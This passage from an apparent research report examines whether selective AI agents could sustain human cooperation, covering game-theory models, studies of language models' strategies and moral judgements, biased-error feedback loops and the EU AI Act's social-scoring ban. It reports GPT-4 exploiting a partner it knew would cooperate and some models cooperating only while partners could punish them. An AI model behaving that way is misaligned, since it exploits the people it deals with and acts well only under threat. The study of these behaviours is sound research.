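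The planner learned to move defectors into small neighbourhoods of highly cooperative people rather than isolate them, and the defectors tended to start cooperating there. McKee and colleagues also tested strategies that separate defectors from cooperators, and their evidence favours keeping defectors connected. The two papers report similar final figures, 79.4% and 77.7%, but these can't show which approach works better because they come from different experiments.

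In the donation game, a defector surrounded by people who help her earns more than any of them, so keeping defectors among cooperators looks unwise. It makes more sense if people behave like the German students, who usually cooperated after their partner had, because a defector who deals mostly with cooperators then has more reason to change. Until she does, her neighbours pay to help her, and the approach would fail with someone who just enjoyed the free help.

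On the programmers' forum, an agent following this approach would still help Tom, perhaps by directing his questions to a few members who reliably answer each other and suggesting that he answer one of theirs. Both experiments predate today's language-model agents and used groups of about 16 people, so neither shows whether this would work on a large public forum.

### Copying machines

Samaritans in the models have an effect only when people copy them, and almost none of these experiments tests whether people do. Participants in a one-shot game cannot adopt another player's strategy, and the students in the repeated games could respond only to their own opponent.

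*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* examines copying directly, but in a problem-solving task. People could benefit from an algorithm's better solutions even when these went against human intuition. But the solutions quickly disappeared as people copied one another, unless people saw the algorithm's solutions repeatedly. Permanent Samaritans would provide this repeated exposure. The result may still not apply to them, because people gain by copying a better solution but lose money by copying a Samaritan.

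The strength of imitation, β, is even less certain. The laboratory estimate that Masuda used came from people who copied other people. Measuring β for AI agents would require showing people what the agents do and earn, then recording how often they switch to the same behaviour. β might also vary with the situation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, students responded more strongly to the profit from cooperating when they both had time to learn and knew they faced a computer.

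### Effects on how people treat each other

Some experiments have mixed people with AI agents, and the results are not especially encouraging for agents that simply contribute. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment in which groups of six had to contribute enough together to avoid a shared loss. Replacing three people with AI agents that had succeeded at this task before did not make groups more successful. The people in the mixed groups earned more on average, which suggests that they contributed less and left more to the agents. The paper also describes a review of over 90 experiments, which concludes that people become more selfish when some of the other players are artificial.

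Machines can also change how people treat each other after the machines are gone. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues in which pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to one another. Automatic steering assistance made people less likely to take turns giving way, even after the researchers switched it off. The assistance was not selective, but the result shows that a helpful machine can weaken reciprocity between people.

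Gu and colleagues (2026) propose that people may carry habits from conversations with AI into their dealings with each other. Yasseri and colleagues also discuss this idea, but caution that nobody has established how long such effects last or how widely they spread. A habit that lasts beyond one encounter becomes a social norm only if people expect the behaviour from each other.

The network experiments come closest to showing that selective machines can make people more cooperative with each other, but those machines changed people's links instead of choosing whom to help. Most of the other experiments, including the one with children and a robot, measured how people treated the machine itself. None of them compared how much people helped one another in groups with discriminatory agents and in groups with Samaritans.

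## Whether language models tell cooperators from defectors

A discriminatory agent on a real forum would probably run on a language model, and it would need abilities that the mathematical models assume. It would have to predict whether a member will help others, judge what that member has done so far, and treat them accordingly. A language model may do one of these well and another badly, so good results on one test don't show that it could do all three.

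### Predicting what a person will do

An AI agent that believed what people said they would do would miss many defections. *Words or Deeds?* (2026), a study of how language models predict users' decisions, recorded what people told an AI agent before each decision in a repeated game. When people said what they would do, they announced cooperation 96% of the time, but they defected after 27.6% of these announcements. These broken promises made up 47.6% of all defections.

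A discriminatory agent that believes announcements would help a defector 47.6% of the time. In the one-shot model with b = 5 and c = 1, agents that never misjudge anyone must make up 20% of the population to sustain cooperation. If agents instead help everyone who announces cooperation, and every cooperator announces it, the share needed rises to 0.2 / (1 − 0.476), or 38%. If a fifth of cooperators say nothing and the agents refuse them, it rises to 62%. If a third say nothing, no share is enough. The 38% figure is probably too low, because people have more reason to lie once an announcement gets them help.

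Language models can use evidence other than what people announce. *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?* tested several models on games from cognitive science, and the best came close to human accuracy in predicting what players would do. But the models missed statistical patterns in the players' choices, and their predictions did not improve as they saw more of those choices. An agent with this weakness might be no better at telling whether someone is a cooperator after forty interactions than after four.

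High accuracy can also be misleading. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners kept changing. With changing partners, a program that always predicted defection would be right 71.5% of the time. An agent that relied on it would refuse to help anyone, so nobody would gain by cooperating. An operator therefore needs to know a predictor's error rate for cooperators and for defectors separately.

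*Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) has the same problem. It presents a statistical model, built from 168,386 decisions, that predicts behaviour from the structure of the game alone. The model predicted behaviour well in experiments not used to build it. This is useful for designing institutions, but the model gives Tom and Carla the same forecast if they play the same game.

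Using a language model as a stand-in for a person carries the opposite risk of overestimating cooperation, because most of the models in the 2026 study cooperated more than people did. Qwen cooperated in every round, and its choices matched people's only 28.5% of the time with changing partners. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compared nine models with people in a large networked experiment. The selected model reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later levelling off, but it matched people less consistently at finer levels of behaviour. A discriminatory agent has to be right about individuals, so a good match to the group average is not enough.

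### Judging what a person has done

Judging what someone has already done should be easier. For *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires and three colleagues gave 21 language models 43,200 short scenes in which one person, the donor, helps another or refuses. In each prompt, they stated the recipient's reputation and asked the model to call the donor good or bad.

All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. They disagreed about bad recipients, and those judgments determine whether an agent can refuse to help a defector and keep its own good reputation. Most approved of helping a bad recipient but differed on refusing one, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging,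 while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very different norms, although they came from the same company.

Pires and his colleagues then simulated 100 people who all adopted a language model's verdicts, with b = 5c and β = 1. With shared reputations, the average level of cooperation near each norm was:

| Norm | Cooperation |
|---|---|
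| Stern judging | 96% |
| Simple standing | 75% |
| Image scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Most of the language models would sustain cooperation at between 50% and 75%. GPT-4o's norm is close to simple standing, but it did worse than that suggests because it sometimes approved of people who refused to help a recipient with a good reputation. When people formed private opinions, Llama 3.3 70B went from the best result to almost no cooperation, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm is close to image scoring, kept a moderate level. A community would therefore have to know how widely its members share reputations before it could choose a language model as judge. The simulation assumes that everyone consults the same model and accepts its judgments, which real people might not do.

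Instructions can change the models' verdicts, sometimes for the worse. When the researchers told the models to maximise cooperation, every model they tested moved towards image scoring, which does worse than simple standing when people share reputations. They also asked models to consider what would happen if everyone judged as the model did. Llama 3.1 8B then called every donor bad, including those who had helped good recipients.

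Wei and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges in their three-player game. They called the two actions X and Y to avoid hinting at the answer with words such as "defect", and ran each case 50 times. Both models approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding in almost every case, much like image scoring. When told that withholding can be justified, they approved of it more often if both co-players were bad, but only occasionally if just one was. Wei and colleagues conclude that current language models are too forgiving to be reliable judges.

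In both studies, the researchers supplied the facts. A forum agent would first have to work out from the log who had helped whom, decide whether a one-line reply counts as help, and notice if Tom had opened a second account. A model that applies a norm correctly could still make many mistakes in these tasks.

### A single defection

Much of the evidence on how language models act comes from repeated games, where the agent can observe its partner's behavior directly. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. In its ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 points and the cooperator got none.

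One opponent was a simple program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, then defected for the rest of the game. It earned 90 points, 18 more than if it had kept cooperating, while the program got 10 points instead of 82. A discriminatory agent that behaved this way would treat someone who cooperated nine times out of ten as a defector. A selfish player could defend GPT-4's choice, since defecting throughout is the equilibrium when both players know how many rounds there are.

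Even when Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. It had enough information to recognise a cooperator but took advantage of its partner. GPT-4 also failed to act on its predictions in the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to choose the same activity but have different favourites. Its partner alternated between the two activities. When asked, GPT-4 predicted the alternation correctly from the fifth round, but it kept choosing its own favourite.

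Changing the prompt helped with both problems. GPT-4 returned to cooperation after a defection if the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. It also began taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes when it had to predict its partner's move before choosing. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without this prediction step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the step slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no significant difference to people's scores.

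Other models of that period behaved differently. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when their opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated.

### Strategies of newer models

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked more recent models what they would do in a game. The payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defected. The researchers asked each model for its first move and for its next move after each possible result of the previous round, 50 times each. They used the frequencies of the answers to work out each model's complete strategy as a player that remembers only one round.

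After mutual cooperation, all five models kept cooperating. After a partner had exploited them, four always defected, while Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times out of 50. The main differences came later:

- Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated again after every other result, a strategy known as Forgiver.
- GPT-4o never cooperated again after any defection, a strategy known as Grim.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move that paid well and otherwise switches. It cooperated after 42% of mutual defections.
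- GPT-5 was between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift.
- Llama used a form of generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes forgives a defection.

These frequencies show how selective each strategy would be in a long relationship. The table compares someone who always defects with someone who means to cooperate but defects by mistake in 5% of rounds. The last column gives the AI share at which the cooperator earns more than the defector in the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. The calculation assumes that GPT-5 always cooperates after mutual defection, as both strategies it resembles do.

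| Language model | Helps the defector | Helps the cooperator who slips | AI share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% of rounds | 95% of rounds | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 44% | no share is enough |
| GPT-4o | never | never | no share is enough |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 92% | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 96% | 36% |

GPT-4o's strategy would tell cooperators from defectors perfectly if nobody made mistakes. With mistakes, it eventually refuses everyone. It would help a cooperator in 80% of rounds over a ten-round relationship, but in only 20% over a hundred rounds. The more forgiving strategies withstand mistakes but give defectors a lot of help, so they need about twice as many agents as perfect recognition does in Booker and colleagues' model.

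With Pal and colleagues' payoffs, Claude's strategy gives people no reason to cooperate in a long game. Someone who always defects against it alternately earns 5 and 1, which averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation. The strategy still won 12 of the 15 tournaments that included games against a copy of itself. Its opponents were the other models' strategies, which rarely defected first, so the tournaments didn't test how well it would do against players who keep defecting.

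A one-round memory is also a simplification, since a real agent would usually have the whole record. Claude became less forgiving when the prompt described the last two rounds. It defected after mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that language models detected a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds, but adapted less well than people. The agent would have to notice such a change if Tom started answering questions.

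Models released since then can write strategies that are quite selective. For *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), researchers had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for playing against each other. The neutral strategies cooperated at these rates:

| Language model | With aggressive strategies | With cooperative strategies |
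|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 29% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 94% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is less lenient than it looks, because its aggressive strategies also cooperated with neutral ones 63% of the time, so the neutral strategies were giving about as much as they got. This is encouraging evidence that a language model can produce a rule that tells cooperators from defectors. But these games had no accidental defections, which caused the difference between GPT-4o and Llama in the previous table.

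A new version of a model can also behave very differently from the old one. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, the rate for OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while the rate for Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. 404 Media had covered an earlier tournament under the headline *Gemini is strict and punitive while ChatGPT is catastrophically cooperative, researchers say*. An operator who upgraded the model behind a forum agent might therefore replace a cooperative agent with one that helps almost no one.

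Affonso also found that Google's newest models cooperated throughout a repeated game but always defected once their partner could no longer punish them. Booker and colleagues' game is played only once, so the partner can never punish the agent. A model that cooperates only under threat of punishment might refuse both cooperators and defectors in that game, no matter how well it could tell them apart.

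### Several neighbours at once

A forum agent would also deal with many people at once. Han, Battu and colleagues placed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ring-shaped networks and instructed them to act like a human, in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (2025). Each agent had two, four or six neighbours and chose one action for all of them. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people had sustained cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating (b/c) was greater than the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of b/c and the number of neighbours. GPT-4 responded somewhat to the payoffs, but it cooperated more with randomly changing partners than with fixed neighbours, the reverse of what people do.

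In another test, the researchers surrounded a language model with four cooperating neighbours for five rounds, then replaced one, two or three of them with defectors. GPT-4 cooperated often at first and almost stopped when three neighbours defected. The paper is inconsistent about which other model adapted in this way, naming Claude in its results and Mistral in its discussion.

Han and colleagues compare GPT-4 to tit-for-tat because of the pattern of its choices, whereas Pal and colleagues worked out full strategies. Each agent in Han and colleagues' study chose one action for all its neighbours, so the design could not show whether GPT-4 would treat individuals differently. An agent that stopped helping three defectors also stopped helping the remaining cooperator. Even with agents reacting to defectors in this way, defectors earned more than cooperators in all the groups of GPT agents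 whose payoffs Han and colleagues compared.

### How wording changes the agent

Adding one sentence to the prompt can turn a language model into a different kind of agent. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, "Be a saint" made four of the five models cooperate unconditionally, like a Samaritan AI, and "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five defect almost always. These are reasonable responses to the instructions. But "Maximize your own number of points", which a company might well include in a prompt, also made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect nearly all the time.

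Other changes are harder to justify. Pal and colleagues changed the prompt from "several rounds" to say that the game would end after each round with a given probability. Llama then switched from generous tit-for-tat to Grim, even when the probability was only 1%, while GPT-4o moved away from Grim and became more forgiving. Anyone who used the first prompt to choose between the two models would therefore have chosen the wrong one for the second.

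The story around the game also affects how much models cooperate. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 cooperated most when the prompt described sharing between friends, although the games were the same. The unit of payoff also had some effect in Akata and colleagues' tests. After a single defection, GPT-4 returned to mutual cooperation in only two versions of the prompt, both of which paid in coins instead of points or dollars.

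Language can have a larger effect. According to *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025), pairs of cooperative Claude 3.5 agents did best when they played in English and received their highest penalties in every other language tested. GPT-4o and Llama 3 were more consistent across languages. If this carried over to a forum, an agent could treat two members with identical records differently because one wrote in French.

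An operator could avoid some of these problems by using the language model only to judge people's conduct and ordinary code to decide whom to help. The code would apply the same rule every time and could forgive a fixed number of defections. But the judgements would still vary. Pires and his colleagues found that nearly all of their 21 models judged donors somewhat differently depending on the gender and region that people's names suggested, and that the situation described made a larger difference. The models' judgements were less certain for a vague request, such as "Liam needs help", than for a specific one, and many requests on a real forum are vague.

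## Harms of selective AI and the law on social scoring

An AI agent that misjudges one group of people more often than another can stop that group from cooperating, which then makes the agent's low rating of the group accurate. The example below uses invented error rates in the one-shot donation game to show how this could happen.

### When the errors fall on one group

Discriminatory agents make up 30% of a large population, with b = 5 and c = 1. The people belong to two groups of equal size. Everyone deals with everyone, but people copy only members of their own group, and nobody copies the agents. Let m be the rate at which the agents mistake cooperators for defectors, and f the rate at which they mistake defectors for cooperators. With these two separate error rates, the earlier condition for cooperation to pay becomes

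αb(1 − m − f) > c.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators mistaken for defectors (m) | 5% | 30% |
| Defectors mistaken for cooperators (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Extra help from cooperating, per game | 1.35 | 0.975 |
| Cost of cooperating, per game | 1 | 1 |
| Long-run result | everyone cooperates | everyone defects |
| Agents' accuracy in the long run | 95% | 95% |

If everyone cooperates at the start, the agents wrongly label 5% of the first group and 30% of the second as defectors. Once the second group has stopped cooperating, the agents correctly label 95% of it as defectors. An auditor who arrived then would find the agents equally accurate for both groups. She could not discover the 30% error rate, because the second group would have no cooperators left to misjudge.

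A developer might then train the agents on these records. The agents could learn to treat membership of the second group as a sign of defection, and refuse to help the first few members who tried cooperating again, even after the original flaw was fixed.

The people whom the agents judge accurately also earn less. While everyone cooperates, members of the first group average 3.9 points per game and members of the second average 3.6. After the second group stops cooperating, the averages fall to 2.2 and 1.8, mainly because half of the people no longer help anyone.

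This result depends on people copying only members of their own group, and real groups are rarely so separate. After the collapse, cooperators in the first group earn more than defectors in the second, so the second group would probably return to cooperating if its members also copied people in the first.

With these numbers, the second group is also only just below the threshold. It would keep cooperating if m were below 28%, or if agents made up 31% of the population instead of 30%. Even then, the agents would refuse the second group's cooperators six times as often as the first group's, and counting cooperators would not reveal this difference.

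### Ratings and names

A group can also be at a disadvantage because the agent has no information about its members. Kas, Corten and van de Rijt (2022), in *The role of reputation systems in digital discrimination*, examine the claim that ratings reduce ethnic discrimination on sharing platforms, which is based on studies that found smaller ethnic disadvantages among users with ratings than among those without. But members of minorities find it harder to get ratings, which may cancel out the benefit. Kas and colleagues found that the reputation system on a motorcycle rental platform did not reduce the initial inequality between otherwise comparable renters of different ethnicities.

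In the example above, suppose the agents judge rated people with 5% errors and refuse to help unrated people. If a share u of a group is unrated, whether or not they cooperate, the extra help from cooperating falls from 1.35 to 1.35 × (1 − u). Cooperating is no longer worthwhile once more than 26% of the group is unrated. The agents could therefore end cooperation in one group without judging any of its rated members unfairly.

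The rental data do not show that this happens. They record who manages to rent a motorcycle, not whether renters become less cooperative after owners turn them away. They do suggest that adding a reputation system to an unequal market can leave it as unequal as before.

Language models' judgements also vary somewhat with the names in a prompt, but the study by Pires and his colleagues gives no reason to expect a gap of 25 percentage points between groups. Near the threshold, a much smaller gap would be enough to end cooperation in one group but not another. If agents make up 23% of the population, a group keeps cooperating when they misjudge its cooperators 5% of the time, but stops when they do so 9% of the time.

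### Looking cooperative

People may also respond to a selective agent by improving their record instead of their behaviour. On the programmers' forum, Tom could post forty one-line answers that help nobody. If the agent's operator then required more answers from everyone, Ana, who answers rarely but well, would have to write more to keep the agent's help.

Researchers call this problem strategic classification. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model it with lenders who use an algorithm to decide who gets a loan. Some applicants are reliable and would repay anyway. They can leave their application as it is or pay to strengthen it. The rest are unreliable, and can either become reliable at a cost of 5 or fake it at a cost of 1. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. Moderate lenders accept reliable applicants but cannot spot fakes. Strict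 lenders reject fakes, but they also reject reliable applicants who haven't strengthened their application and unreliable ones who have improved. An applicant therefore gets:

| | Moderate lender | Strict lender |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable, changes nothing | 50 | 0 |
| Reliable, strengthens application | 45 | 45 |
| Unreliable, fakes | 49 | −1 |
| Unreliable, improves | 45 | −5 |

Unreliable applicants fake because faking earns them 4 points more than improving, whether the lender is moderate or strict. A lender gains 10 points from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one, so moderate lenders lose money and strict ones replace them. Reliable applicants then have to strengthen their applications. When half of the applicants are reliable, every starting point that Couto and colleagues tried ended this way. All the lenders' decisions are then correct, but nobody has improved, and the reliable applicants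 each give up 5 points to show that they were already reliable.

If moderate lenders can spot every fake, the outcome changes, and 96% of starting points lead to a combination of moderate lenders, reliable applicants who pay nothing extra, and unreliable applicants who improve. Couto and colleagues consider perfect detection unrealistic.

Updating the algorithm more often may not help. When 85% of applicants are reliable and each good loan brings a gain of 20, the population sometimes settles with moderate lenders who accept every fake. This happens from 30% of starting points when lenders and applicants adapt equally fast, and from 52% when lenders adapt five times faster. Fast lenders probably relax their standards before reliable applicants start to strengthen their applications, and then have no reason to tighten those standards. Couto and colleagues treat this as a bad result because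 the lenders lose money on fakes, but reliable applicants are better off because they get loans without having to strengthen their applications.

Faking can undermine a discriminatory agent in the same way. Suppose that, in the earlier donation game with 30% agents, people lose a fifth as many points by pretending to cooperate as by cooperating, and agents catch half of the pretenders but otherwise make no mistakes. Cooperators then gain a net 0.5 points per game from the agents' help, pretenders gain 0.55 and open defectors gain nothing. People would therefore learn to pretend, and the agents would record half of them as cooperators even though nobody was cooperating. The agents would have to catch more than 53% of pretenders to make real cooperation the better choice.

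### More cooperation, less welfare

Even real cooperation can lower social welfare, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) defines as the population's total payoff minus what an outside institution spends on incentives. In a review of models and experiments, *Cooperation versus social welfare*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should aim for social welfare instead of cooperation alone, because hidden costs can mean that more cooperation does not bring more welfare. Han, Duong and Perc (2024) had already raised this problem in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*. For example, third-party punishment gave Dasgupta and Musolesi's learning agents more cooperation but lower total rewards than direct punishment did.

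The main hidden cost of discriminatory agents is finding out who cooperates. In the earlier case of 27 agents and 100 people at β = 1, people earn about 2.5 points more per game with discriminatory agents than with Samaritans. Nearly everyone cooperates when the agents are discriminatory, so both kinds of agent help in almost every game and cost about the same to run, apart from tracking. Tracking is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 2.5 points for each game a person plays, which is two and a half times the cost of helping someone. At β = 0.1, Samaritans alone produce nearly full cooperation, so money spent on tracking is wasted.

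Calculating the total payoff also requires deciding whose payoffs count. In this model people help the agents too, which lowers each person's payoff by about 0.2 points per game and gives the agents about 1.1. If software doesn't benefit from help, a total that includes the agents' payoffs overstates how well off the population is.

Welfare can also differ greatly when levels of cooperation are similar, as *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out. In the example with two groups, a 31% share of agents keeps everybody cooperating, but members of the second group lose about 0.47 points per game to wrongful refusals, compared with 0.08 in the first. Each wrongful refusal reduces the combined score by 4 points, because the person loses help worth 5 and the agent saves only 1.

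### What the EU prohibits

An agent that decides whom to help by keeping records of people's conduct may sound like the "social scoring" that the European Union has banned. The ban is in Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies that sell such a system as well as to those that use one, if all of these conditions hold:

- The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time", using their social behaviour or personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
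- The resulting score leads to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of a person or group.
- This treatment takes place in a social context "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or it is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity", or both.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) clarify how far the ban on social scoring reaches. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The ban covers private companies as well as governments. The AI need not make the decision alone, as long as its output plays a sufficiently important part. Treatment can be unfavourable if someone fares worse than others, even without actual harm. This may include missing a reward that others receive, which matters here because a discriminatory agent works by rewarding cooperators.

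Other forms of selectiveness fall outside the ban. A single rating from one specific situation normally doesn't count as an evaluation over time, so the ban probably wouldn't cover an agent that reacted only to a person's last move. The Commission does warn against attempts to get around this condition. The ban protects people, not companies, so it generally wouldn't cover an agent that judged Ana's and Carla's firms by how the firms had traded. It also doesn't cover ratings that users give each other, unless an AI system combines them with other information to classify people.

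The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But companies that violate the ban risk the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. Because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

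So far the threat of enforcement seems to be mostly theoretical. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules for enforcing it since 2 August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF that appeared by March 2026, reports that no authority had announced any action over social scoring. On 29 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office used its formal powers to request information for the first time, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but it asked about the safety of general-purpose models and the data and copyright practices behind them.

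If the forum's operator built its agent on another company's model, a national authority would normally be responsible for the agent. The AI Office would be responsible instead if the model's developer had also built the agent, or if the agent were part of one of the very large platforms that the EU supervises directly.

### The same record in two settings

Suppose the forum's agent refuses to help Tom because of his record there. The first two conditions probably hold, since the agent classifies him by his behaviour over time and he fares worse as a result. The third probably doesn't, because his record comes from the same forum and having to answer a few questions before getting more help seems proportionate to what he did.

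In a similar example from the Commission, an online shop may use AI scoring to give faster refunds to customers who buy often and return little, because the advantage is proportionate and everyone else can still use the standard returns process. Tom can likewise still ask the human members. His case would be stronger if the agent had become the only practical source of answers, or if it permanently refused to help him over a few questions.

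Suppose a bank's AI system turns Tom down for a mortgage because of the same forum record. This is very likely unlawful, because free-riding among programmers has no apparent connection with repaying a loan. It is also very likely unlawful for the forum's agent to refuse him because he pays his bills late. The Commission gives similar examples of a credit agency that uses unrelated personal characteristics to decide on housing loans, and a life insurer that uses unrelated spending data from a bank to set premiums.

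The case is harder if a second programmers' forum imports Tom's record from the first. The purpose is the same, but he may not have expected anyone to carry his record over. The Commission says that authorities must decide such questions case by case, considering people's reasonable expectations among other things. Their decisions would matter for Pires and Santos's AI, because its many instances share one set of opinions. Sharing those opinions within a forum looks fairly safe, but sharing them across everything a person does online would come close to what the ban is meant to prevent.

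Song and colleagues' agents, which make low offers to people who would accept them, may be harder to justify than the agent that refuses Tom. Someone who would settle for little has done nothing wrong, so it is unclear what behaviour would make the worse offer proportionate. The Commission gives exploitative differential pricing as an example of disproportionate treatment.

An agent not covered by the ban must still comply with other laws. If its errors harm one ethnic group more than others, it may break EU discrimination law even though it uses only forum records. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits the use of personal data for new purposes and restricts fully automated decisions. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on it.

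The European Commission describes an example, resembling the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority uses AI to label some parents as deliberate or grossly negligent fraudsters, partly because of low income or dual nationality. The authority stops many of these parents' benefits, demands repayment and excludes them from its standard debt arrangements, and many families fall deeply into debt. Their unpaid debts could then seem to confirm the system's judgment that they were unreliable, much as the second group's defections did in the example above.

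### Making selective agents less harmful

An operator could start by helping people when it doesn't know whether they cooperate. In the example with ratings, helping everyone without a rating weakens the incentive to cooperate exactly as much as refusing them all, because either way an unrated person is treated the same whether or not she cooperates. Helping them uses more of the operator's resources but avoids turning away unrated cooperators. Because defectors could return under new accounts, this policy works best where opening an account takes some effort.

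Random generosity is less attractive because if an agent helps a fraction g of the people it would otherwise refuse, the incentive to cooperate shrinks by that fraction. The first group would not fall below the threshold until g exceeded 26%, but the second group is already below it and would fall further. Generosity strengthens the incentive only if the agent directs it at doubtful cases where most people are in fact cooperators.

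The best evidence for generosity is still how students responded to Hilbe and colleagues' generous programs. But each program dealt with one person repeatedly, so the result may not apply to strangers.

Appeals can correct mistakes. Suppose that everyone the agents refuse can appeal at no cost, and that half of the refused cooperators but only 5% of the refused defectors succeed. For the second group, m falls from 30% to 15% and f rises from 5% to about 10%. The extra help from cooperating rises from 0.975 to 1.13, so cooperators again do better than defectors. The first group's figure falls slightly, from 1.35 to 1.32. But the reviewers have to be good at telling cooperators from defectors. If 15% of the refused defectors won their appeals, the second group's figure would be 0.99 and cooperation would still fail.

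Couto and colleagues tested a related remedy called algorithmic recourse, in which strict lenders tell rejected applicants what to change and accept those who really improve. When the population starts with an even mix of strategies, all unreliable applicants end up improving. However, about 65% of lenders stay strict, so every reliable applicant still has to strengthen an application that was already good enough. When most lenders start out moderate and most applicants start out improving, the population cycles. Lenders relax, faking increases, lenders become stricter, and applicants go back to improving. Reliable applicants avoid the extra effort in this cycle.

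In the model, strict lenders still catch every fake after explaining what they look for. This assumption is optimistic, because people can use the explanation to learn what to fake. Operators in the EU may have to explain their decisions anyway. FPF notes that in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions have a right to meaningful information about how the system reached their score.

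Defectors can reform more easily if the agents forget old conduct. Suppose Tom starts cooperating but the agents go on treating him as a defector for the next n games. He loses 1 point in each of those games, then gains 0.35 points per game once the agents recognise the change, at the first group's error rates. He breaks even after about 3.9n games in total. That is 39 games if the agents take 10 to recognise the change, and 386 if they take 100, by which time he may well have left. A short memory also limits how long a former cooperator can keep getting help for her past conduct.

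Discarding old records leaves less evidence for each judgement, so a few accidental lapses can make a cooperator look like a defector. Never forgetting is worse still, as GPT-4o's unforgiving strategy showed. How long a forum should keep its records would depend on how often members visit and how often the agent errs.

Finally, an operator can limit what the agent may judge. The EU's ban already rules out judging people on most conduct from unrelated settings, and an operator could also remove names, nationality and language from the agent's input. These limits leave the agent with less information for judging people, particularly newcomers. Kas and colleagues recommend that platforms help users collect ratings. On the forum, the agent could do this by passing new members a few questions they can answer.
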